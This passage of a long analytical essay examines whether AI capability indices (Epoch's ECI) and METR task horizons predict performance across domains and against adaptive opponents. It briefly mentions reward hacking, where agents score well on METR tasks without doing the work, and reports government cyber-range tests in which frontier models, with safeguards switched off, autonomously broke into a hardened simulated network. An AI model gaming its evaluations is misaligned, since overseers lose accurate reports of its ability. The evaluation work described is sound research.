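- multiplying by the slope gives 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966
- the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)) = 1 / 1.381, or 72%

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so GPT-5's expected score there is 59%. The slope also determines how much progress a benchmark can measure. Raising a score from 20% to 80% is a change of 2.77 in log-odds, which requires a gain of about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

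The current version of the index fits the same formula with a Bayesian method. It also requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about exactly how capable a model is.

The formula fits most benchmarks well. Ho and colleagues found an average R² between predicted and actual scores of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 0.71 for those with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate how well the formula predicts, because it was fitted to the same scores. The errors follow the pattern that Epoch AI called Claudiness, in which Claude models score higher than predicted on software repairs and lower on recognising places from pictures.

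Training for the tests is another possible source of error. The researchers estimated capability twice, once from recent benchmarks that large developers report in their announcements and once from recent benchmarks they don't. The first estimate was only 0.12 units higher on average, a difference that could easily be chance. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart.

### From the index to task horizon

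Ho and colleagues looked for a link between capability scores and task horizon because a score of 2.65 means nothing by itself. They took the models whose horizons METR had measured, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on a random 60% of them, and checked it on the other 40%. The R² was 0.85, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. This is the main evidence for the second step in the chain of inference, that task horizon loads on the general capability factor.

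Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Only 18 of the 38 had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. This was despite its bug-fixing tasks being much more like METR's tasks than GPQA's science questions are. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

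All of these numbers are unstable because the samples are small. Even the 0.85 is probably based on only about ten held-out models. The random split also makes the test easier than a forecast, because the held-out models came out in the same years as the others, so shared progress over time could explain much of the fit.

The fitted line, with the horizon in minutes, is

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

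For GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, *C* is 2.65, which gives a predicted horizon of 181 minutes. METR measured 137 minutes, so the prediction is about a third too high for this model. Because the horizon depends exponentially on capability, an error of 0.1 units in *C* changes the prediction by a factor of 1.45. The ten best models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of one another.

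The formula also converts a trend in capability into a trend in horizon. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The constant 4.58 cancels when we compare one year with the next, which leaves

e^(3.69 × 0.55) = e^2.03 ≈ 7.6

So the horizon grows by a factor of about 7.6 a year and doubles every 12 × ln 2 / 2.03 ≈ 4.1 months. The doubling time in the paper's main text is about five months, but this formula gives about four. The ends of the interval correspond to growth factors of 5.3 and 11.8 a year.

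Other data support a pace in this range. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an analysis of METR's 2026 figures, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth corresponds to 0.62 capability units a year, inside the interval.

Comparing the 2025 paper's scale with the public index gives another check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are about 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit is about 24 points. One doubling of the horizon takes 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points, which is close to the five points in Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

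Frontier models have since scored much higher. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with the new record. Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

A score of 174 is 24 points above GPT-5's. At five points per doubling, that is 4.8 doublings, which would raise GPT-5's horizon from two hours and 17 minutes to about 64 hours. The best horizon after METR's November update was about 40 hours, or a working week. The 2025 conversion therefore still gives the right order of magnitude, even though the horizon has grown nearly twentyfold and METR has added longer tasks.

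### Do the two measures share their data?

Ho and colleagues' paper does not list METR's results among its benchmarks, so the R² of 0.85 is not circular in the sense of comparing METR's results with an index built partly from them. In the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff confirmed that the index did not include METR's benchmarks at launch, but said they might add them.

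The ECI accepts only scores from 0 to 1, which excludes a horizon measured in hours but would allow METR's success rates on individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) treats the ECI and METR's horizon as separate measures. There is no sign that the horizon feeds into the index.

The two overlap in subject matter, since both include a lot of programming. In the same study, Epoch AI compared trends in four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon, an index of maths benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. Progress on the first three sped up when reasoning models arrived, and scores for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as those for other models. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration.

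Epoch AI's explanation is that developers concentrate their training on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML also tests programming, but it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Another possible reason is that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. If the first explanation is right, the ECI and the horizon rise together partly because both are measured largely on tasks that developers train for. The ECI would then be a worse guide to tasks that developers neglect, even programming tasks.

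### Forecasting one model's horizon

A correlation that holds across dozens of models can still give a poor estimate for the next one. Aigazine's *Epoch Data Shows Gemini 3 Pro Leads with 4.9-Hour Time Horizon* reported that Epoch AI had estimated horizons from ECI scores with an R² of 0.92, and that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 2.6 hours. METR measured four hours and 49 minutes, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 4-Hour 49-Minute Median on METR Tasks*. Claudiness would lead us to expect an underestimate, but one model isn't enough to confirm that explanation.

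Claude Mythos Preview was a harder test because it was much more capable than earlier models. Anthropic publishes its own version of the ECI, which adds its internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data. Few models have scores on both sets of benchmarks, according to online notes from *Epoch AI*, so Anthropic's numbers can't be compared directly with the public ones.

In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant read the ECI values off Anthropic's chart and fitted a straight line from them to the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, with an R² above 0.99. The line predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, and a similar line predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours.

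Other forecasts for the same model used different scores. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a combined score for 14 reasoning-era models, with an R² of 0.977. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the jump in ECI since Claude Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings of that model's 12-hour horizon. A commenter discussing Anthropic's system card used only the SWE-bench Verified score.

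| Forecast | Based on | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donahue | A combined capability score | 16 hours | not given |
| *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (comment) | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4 hours | 11 hours |
| *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* | Anthropic's index | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| *Over eight months of progress in two* | The jump in ECI | 87 hours | not given |

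The longest of the four forecasts is more than five times the shortest, even though two of them came from nearly perfect fits. R² measures how closely the earlier models lie to the line. Mythos Preview was well beyond those models, so a small difference in slope leads to a large difference in hours.

METR could not determine which 50% forecast was best because its longest task took people 30 hours and very few took more than 16. It could only establish that the 50% horizon was above 16 hours. The 80% horizon was within the test's range, at three hours and six minutes. The 80% forecast from Anthropic's index was therefore about 1.8 times too high, and the one from SWE-bench Verified was 3.5 times too high.

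The consultant defended the method in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview from February or March, while Anthropic's index scores were for the version announced in April. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions in hacking tests. A similar gap in software engineering could explain the miss, but nobody can check this until METR tests the later version.

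The same post shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated the model's score from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for earlier launches. Its scores for older models also shifted slightly. With the new scores, the consultant's forecast for Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 to 33.8 hours, and the 80% forecast fell from 5.5 to 4.6 hours.

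The estimate for Opus 4.5 was too low by a factor of about 1.8, and the 80% forecast for Mythos Preview was too high by about the same factor. Errors of this size matter a lot for judging what a particular model can do. They matter less for predicting when models will reach a given horizon, because when horizons double every four months or so, a factor of 1.8 is only about three and a half months of progress.

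## Does a task horizon in one domain predict the horizon in another?

The forecasts for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview were for METR's own tasks, which are mostly programming. Contests differ from those tasks in many ways besides having an opponent. If the trend doesn't hold for fixed tasks outside programming, it is unlikely to hold for contests.

### What METR's horizons cover

Before the November 2026 update, METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent makes six attempts at each task, and software scores the results. METR's staff then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the work.

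Kwa and colleagues originally found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

METR warns against treating these horizons as a measure of work in general. The people whose completion times set the task lengths had no background in the projects, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that software can't score. Agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

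The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an opponent, so a long horizon on programming tasks doesn't guarantee success even on other fixed tasks.

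### Estimating horizons from published scores

In July 2025, METR looked for similar trends in other domains, using published scores on nine existing benchmarks rather than new experiments. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, so the researchers estimated them. For OSWorld, in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, they used the length of the benchmark's human demonstrations, increased to allow for the 28% of tasks that people failed. For a mock version of the AIME, a school maths contest, they divided the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions, assuming that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest.

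When a benchmark had scores for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR could fit both the horizon and β, the steepness of the success curve. Many leaderboards publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. In those cases METR assumed that β was 0.6, its average on the original suite, and chose the horizon that made the curve's average success rate over all the tasks match the published score.

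How much that assumption matters depends on the agent's score. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes. An agent that scores 50% overall has a horizon of 4 minutes whatever β is. But for an agent that scores 89%, the horizon is 64 minutes if β is 0.6 and 26 minutes if β is 1.2.

The error is therefore largest for models that have nearly mastered a benchmark, and it can make growth look faster than it is. METR found this when it tested the rough method on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. On METR's own tasks, the rough and full methods agreed to within a factor of two, and usually to within 25%.

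| Domain | Benchmarks or data | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, science and maths | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond, MATH, mock AIME | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driving software | Based on time between failures | About 20 months |
| Video questions | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | None |

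The programming, science and maths benchmarks test different knowledge, yet their horizons were within a factor of about four of one another. Horizons for computer use were much shorter. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined in OSWorld, so part of the gap may come from poor tools. But models also had short horizons on WebArena, where an agent can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a screenshot.

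### A hundredfold gap is about two years

Because horizons grow exponentially, even a large gap can correspond to a modest delay. If horizons double every four months, a 100-fold gap (about 6.6 doublings) is a delay of about 27 months, and a 40-fold gap (about 5.3 doublings) is a delay of about 21 months. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind.

A domain can therefore have a much lower level (its horizon on a given date) than another but the same slope (the rate at which the horizon doubles). If the horizons for computer use and programming both double every four months, the programming horizon stays 100 times as long and computer use stays 27 months behind. A forecaster could then measure the horizon for computer use once and project it forward using the slope from programming.

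However, small differences in slope soon matter. If the computer-use horizon doubled every five months instead of every four, the hundredfold gap would grow to about 230-fold in two years. The self-driving horizon grew much more slowly, at around 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, a horizon grows 8-fold in five years, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold.

Self-driving was also the only domain that METR measured outside a benchmark, and the only one full of people who react to what the AI does, though they aren't trying to make it fail. Either fact might explain why its horizon grew slowly, but one example isn't enough to tell. METR also notes that benchmark creators may choose domains where progress is likely soon, which would bias the comparison towards fast-growing horizons. The sample covers almost none of the skills needed in management or nursing, the two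 most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the slope doesn't hold even for real research work inside AI companies. Naam compared 80% horizons on internal work with horizons converted from ECI scores. The internal horizons were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google, and OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

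The difference in level is plausible, given METR's warnings about real jobs. The evidence on slope is weaker because it covers four months and uses converted horizons instead of measured ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives a slightly longer series. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from an estimated 23% in March to 46% in October.

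If β is also 0.6 for this work, that rise amounts to 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. The implied 50% horizon in October is a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. On this rough calculation, the horizon on real work is much shorter but grows at nearly the same rate. The true β could be different, and OpenAI's staff may have become better at setting up tasks for agents.

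### Messier tasks

METR has also looked for differences within its own suite. Kwa and colleagues scored each of the longer tasks from 0 to 16, with one point for each feature that makes real work "messier" than a typical benchmark, such as limited resources or no clear description of how the work will be scored. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

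Models succeed less often on messier tasks but improve on them at a similar pace, which matches the pattern in computer use. The range of messiness is narrow, though, since even the tasks in the messier half of the suite are cleaner than most real projects.

Only two of the 16 features directly concern other agents. One is whether anything in the task exploits the AI's suboptimal behaviour, as a competitor would. The other is whether the task requires real-time coordination, which might be with a partner instead of a rival. Contests often have other features on the list, such as an environment that changes by itself and mistakes that can't be undone, but these also occur in tasks without an opponent, such as cooking a meal.

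Each feature adds one point to the messiness score, so the presence of an opponent counts the same as a missing description of how the task is scored. A task could score high without an opponent, and a simple board game against a grandmaster could score fairly low.

### Is human time the right unit?

All of these comparisons assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using 26 models' results on METR's 228 tasks. METR models difficulty as rising linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better.

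The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect a straight line for tasks longer than those in the suite.

In some domains, such as questions about videos, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time predicts poorly, a horizon in hours has little meaning and is even less useful for comparison with the horizon for programming.

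But the trend on METR's tasks doesn't depend much on the unit. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a single ability for each model and linearly rescaled it to METR's scale, without converting it back through the curve. The results matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart therefore tracks one underlying ability on these tasks, even if the hours are sometimes misleading. Forecasts about contests require only an estimate of that ability.

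### Do a few long tasks carry the trend?

The newest models' positions on METR's chart depend on the longest tasks in its suite, which has few of them. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that estimates of how long tasks take humans are more often guesses when the tasks are long. Cotra gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the time, the newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the recent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

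*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

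The slope of the horizon trend is more robust than its level because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out when we compare one year with the next. An error that grows with task length would still distort the slope. For example, METR may have hired stronger programmers to time the harder tasks. An ordinary programmer would then take longer on the long tasks than METR recorded, and the true horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

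Later results are also evidence against the acceleration being an artifact. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By November, the best models had reached about 40 hours on a suite with longer tasks. If a shortage of long tasks had been inflating the trend, adding more of them should have slowed it.

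### Hacking a network that doesn't fight back

Offensive cyber work looks like the domain closest to a contest, because people design computer security to make attackers fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured horizons for it much as METR does for software. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025. In February 2026 the institute revised this to 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.

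Revising the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months raises the projected two-year increase in the task horizon from eightfold to 34-fold. Newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat even the faster projection. The 4.7-month estimate is close to the doubling time on METR's tasks.

The institute's explanation also fits a common factor. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges from general gains in programming and autonomy, without developers explicitly training for it.

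The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into from start to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses.

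The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what ordinary users can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, but a setup error gave it a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

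Zero Energy is still a fixed task, because no security team was watching the network. The AI Security Institute had earlier said that its ranges lacked features such as active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had stronger controls than The Last Ones, but nobody studied the model's moves and changed the defences in response. The model could fail at one approach and try another without anyone revoking its access or disconnecting a machine.

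The result is therefore strong evidence that progress on fixed tasks extends to well-secured networks, but it doesn't measure how well the model performs against an opponent. Even the fastest run lasted long enough for a security team to step in, and the test can't show whether a team would have noticed the attack or whether the model could have adapted to the team's response.

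## Is the common factor one ability, or many abilities improved at once?

The AI Security Institute attributes the rise in hacking ability to general gains in programming and autonomy. If that is right, models can improve a lot at things nobody trained them to do. The correlations between benchmarks don't settle whether they can. In the analysis that found the Claudiness component, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two scenarios that would each produce a strong general capability factor.

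In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes their models better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve each ability.

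Burnham finds examples of both in the history of AI. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and couldn't do anything else. Later, language models trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text began to beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Burnham thinks Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which may be stronger evidence, although they might do so even if training transferred well.

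### Why both worlds give the same table

If a new model scores ten points higher than the last one in maths, programming and law, one ability may have improved, or three teams may each have improved a different ability. The scores, their correlations and their principal components would be the same either way.

The two worlds differ on tasks that no team worked on. If nobody trained the model for poker, its poker should still improve along with everything else in the deep world, but not in the contingent one. We can therefore use task horizons to forecast contest results only if the real world is close to the deep one, or if developers also train for contests.

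Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy that every test draws on. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that tests correlate because the abilities they use overlap. Suppose each test uses a random half of a large pool of small, independent abilities. Any two tests then share half of their abilities, and their scores correlate at 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component would account for 55% of the variance, about as much as in Epoch AI's PCA, even though no ability in the pool is general. On this view, performance in a contest would follow the common factor only to the extent that the contest uses abilities the benchmarks also use.

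### How release dates create a common factor

Two skills can also correlate when they share nothing except the calendar. Suppose developers improve both skills steadily, so that each equals a model's release date *T* plus its own random noise:

skill A = T + a, skill B = T + b

The noise terms *a* and *b* are independent and have a variance of 1. The skills have only *T* in common, so their covariance is Var(T), and each has a variance of Var(T) + 1. That gives

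correlation = Var(T) / (Var(T) + 1)

If the release dates have a variance of 4, the correlation is 4 / 5 = 0.8. Among models released closer together, with a variance of 0.25, it is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. If *T* is in years and releases are evenly spaced, a variance of 4 corresponds to a span of about seven years, and a variance of 0.25 to about 21 months. With ten such skills, the first component would account for 82% of the variance over the longer span and 28% over the shorter one.

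Zhu's adjustment for release date would reduce the correlation in this invented example to zero, but it doesn't do so in real tables. Krakauer found that release dates explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks. After the adjustment, all ten pairs among five benchmarks still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

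Zhu's newer leaderboard gives a similar result when each model counts once instead of once per reasoning setting. The main factor's share of the common variance falls from 90% to 66%. Zhu also warns against treating the date as noise, because later models have better data and algorithms.

Release date explains part of the common factor, but clearly not all of it. The rest could reflect either one ability or many abilities improved at once. A developer with more money than its rivals can pay to improve maths and programming at the same time, which would make the two correlate even among models released on the same day.

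### Did the factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

If the factor were one fixed ability, its share of the variance should stay fairly stable as models change. Krakauer tested this using 14 benchmarks and 39 models that seven developers released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so the comparison over time uses four older benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval (short programming problems) and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH.

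| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that abilities rose together in 2023 because every developer was improving its models in the same way, by training larger ones on more data. Developers then began to specialise. In the last period, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did especially well on hard maths, and a second component appeared that separated skill at hard maths from broad recall.

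The last row is weak evidence because it covers only four models. Even if four benchmarks had nothing in common, chance alignment among four models' scores would still produce a first component with about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer ran parallel analysis on the two middle periods but could not apply it here, and calls the second component only a descriptive observation. Ceiling effects may also have contributed to the fall. The best models now get nearly everything right on some of these old tests, so the remaining differences between them are largely noise.

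The decline between the two middle periods is better supported. With GPQA Diamond added, the share fell from 92% to 77%, and each period was short enough that release dates mattered little. But each period included only seven models. Later tables are also evidence against a collapse, since Zhu's first component explained 79% of the variance in July 2026, long after reasoning models had become standard.

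Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After the first component was removed from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between residuals were negative, with an average of -0.24. But removing the component would produce almost the same average even without trade-offs. When the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, a model's five residuals must add up to about zero, so a high residual on one benchmark has to be offset by lower ones elsewhere. If the residuals also vary equally, their average correlation must be about -1/4.

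MATH and GPQA Diamond remained positively correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests separate groups of benchmarks for hard reasoning and routine execution. The hard-reasoning group was unstable, though, because its correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.13 within periods.

### Which tests get built, and which tasks get trained

Krakauer points out that models differ from people in that developers know the benchmarks and train models towards them, so the tests help shape the abilities they measure. This difference affects all of these tables.

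The choice of benchmarks adds to this effect. A benchmark needs answers that are easy to score consistently, preferably by computer. The same property makes a task easy to train on with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner gives this as one reason why AI is much better at some tasks than at others that seem equally hard. Maths and programming have clear reward signals, unlike business strategy or arranging a summer of camps for several children. A table of benchmarks therefore contains mostly tasks that developers can train for, and in the contingent world scores on those tasks would rise together.

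Toner lists the presence of adversaries as a separate source of unevenness. A military user's opponent has strong reasons to make the AI fail, whereas nobody is trying to do so when scientists use AI in their own research. A model could therefore do worse against such an opponent, even on work it does well for a cooperative user.

Burnham suspects that benchmarks get more attention when top models do badly on them. This kind of selection would favour tests of whatever developers have neglected. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret the single factor they found as a weakness of the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53% presented any evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

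To distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which models have not trained on, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. Such a benchmark is hard to identify because outsiders don't know what data models were trained on. Contests against people who adapt are a promising candidate, because an opponent can keep creating situations that no training set contains. A model may still have trained on the game, so the choice of game would matter.

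### Does a point on the scale mean anything?

Even if the factor does reflect a single ability, nobody can yet measure how much of it a model has, Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The available scales can rank models, but the gaps between their scores have no clear meaning. Similarly, someone who gets six questions right on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would say they are 50% better.

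The distances between ECI scores come from the S-curve that links capability to benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves fit the benchmark scores just as well. Lewis notes that R² rose from 0.86 to 0.87 when Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at both ends.

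Changing the curve for every benchmark at once makes little difference to the overall trend. Assuming that all benchmarks have the same curve shape is a more serious problem. If harder benchmarks had slightly different curves from easier ones, the same scores could fit steady, accelerating or slowing progress.

Task horizons have a natural unit and a true zero, but Lewis thinks they don't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research. On a logarithmic scale, it added 1.3 doublings, which seems more sensible, but we can't tell from the data which scale is right.

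Lewis also questions whether the ECI and the horizon are independent evidence that progress sped up in 2024. New benchmarks around that time emphasised maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models. METR's longer tasks may similarly separate models more sharply than its short ones. Both trend lines could then bend upwards for the same reason, even if capability grew steadily. Lewis considers this far from proven, since a real acceleration would look much the same.

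The comments under the post offer several replies:

- **Temperature scales are conventional too.** One degree near absolute zero means something very different to a physicist from one degree at room temperature. Scientists manage by building models that connect what they can measure to the outcomes they need, and by testing those models continually.
- **The people who produce these metrics already agree.** One commenter writes that basically everyone who works on them accepts the argument.
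- **The ECI and the horizon measure the same thing in different units.** Steady growth in one is exponential growth in the other, so the charts don't conflict.

The reply about temperature is the most useful for forecasting contests. A forecaster can plot win rates against the ECI and see whether a curve fits, without assuming that every ECI point represents an equal amount of intelligence. Stretching the scale changes the curve but not the predictions within the range of existing models. Forecasts beyond that range depend on how the forecaster extends the curve, so Lewis's objection matters more for predicting a date than for predicting which of two current models will win.

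### Does training on one task improve others?

Experiments can show what happens when a developer works on only one ability, which correlations can't. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 small open models before and after reinforcement learning, on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains covered by the training and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. One programming model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other domains.

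Those models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. The first copy trained on maths, the second on programming, and the third on questions from knowledge-heavy fields such as law and finance. Training on maths helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with the knowledge-heavy fields. Training on those fields did help with maths and programming.

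*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Training on open-ended chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved maths and programming nearly as much as maths training did. Training on tasks whose answers a program could check brought only limited gains on open-ended tasks. This is a problem for forecasts based on task horizons, because METR's tasks also have results that software can check.

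Both studies used small models that answer questions in a single response, and training may transfer more in larger agents. Developers report conflicting results for such agents. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reinforcement learning on a wide range of synthetic agent tasks improved scores on τ²-Bench, the customer-service test, and on two benchmarks of tool use, but training restricted to programming and search did not. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), however, describes another large model in which extensive training on programming tasks also improved other agentic work, maths and general reasoning.

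Two studies from Surge AI give more detail on what carries over. The company sells training data, so it benefits if training transfers. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office-type tasks that included no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It also tested its code in 73% of runs, up from 38%. However, the model had first learned to imitate 3,000 successful runs by another model, and the study doesn't show how much of the change came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning.

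The later study, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), skipped the imitation stage. Reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks improved scores on all six outside programming benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20 points. The largest gain was on projects much longer than any in the training set, where the model completed five of 20, up from one. The researchers conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and had learned "a way of finishing work", namely to keep track of every requirement and check its results.

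Habits like these would help with almost any long task, which may partly explain why task horizon correlates with so many benchmarks. They are general, but they are not the single ability of the deep world. Checking one's work should also help in a contest, but it doesn't help a model predict what the opponent will do next.

There is some evidence that skills transfer from contests to fixed tasks. *Stratagem* (2026) trained models by having them play games against themselves, then tested them on maths, science and programming. Training on several games gave the best results on six of the nine benchmarks, with especially large gains in competition maths. Contests and fixed tasks seem to require some of the same abilities. But a forecast from task horizons depends on transfer in the other direction, from programming and maths to contests, which none of these experiments tested.

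If gains in trained abilities only partly carry over to contests, the delay will grow over time. Suppose developers raise the abilities they train for by 14 ECI points a year, the recent pace, and an untrained ability improves half as much. After two years, the trained abilities will have gained 28 points and the untrained one 14, so the untrained one will be a year behind. After four years, it will be two years behind. A forecaster who measured the delay once and assumed it would stay the same, as it roughly has for computer use, would predict success against opponents too early.

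## What would make performance against opponents a separate, lagging ability?

If training on programming only partly helps with contests, results against opponents will fall further behind results on fixed tasks every year. They could also trail by a constant amount, or not rise with fixed-task results at all, and each case needs a different forecast.

### Three hypotheses

The formula behind the ECI gives a common way to write these cases down. For a model with capability *C* on a fixed task with difficulty *D* and slope α, the probability of success *p* follows

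ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

For a contest, let *p* be the probability of beating one particular opponent, such as a poker professional, who adapts during a match but whose skill stays the same from year to year.

On the harder-task hypothesis, the contest requires the same capability as fixed tasks, and the opponent only adds some difficulty δ:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D − δ)

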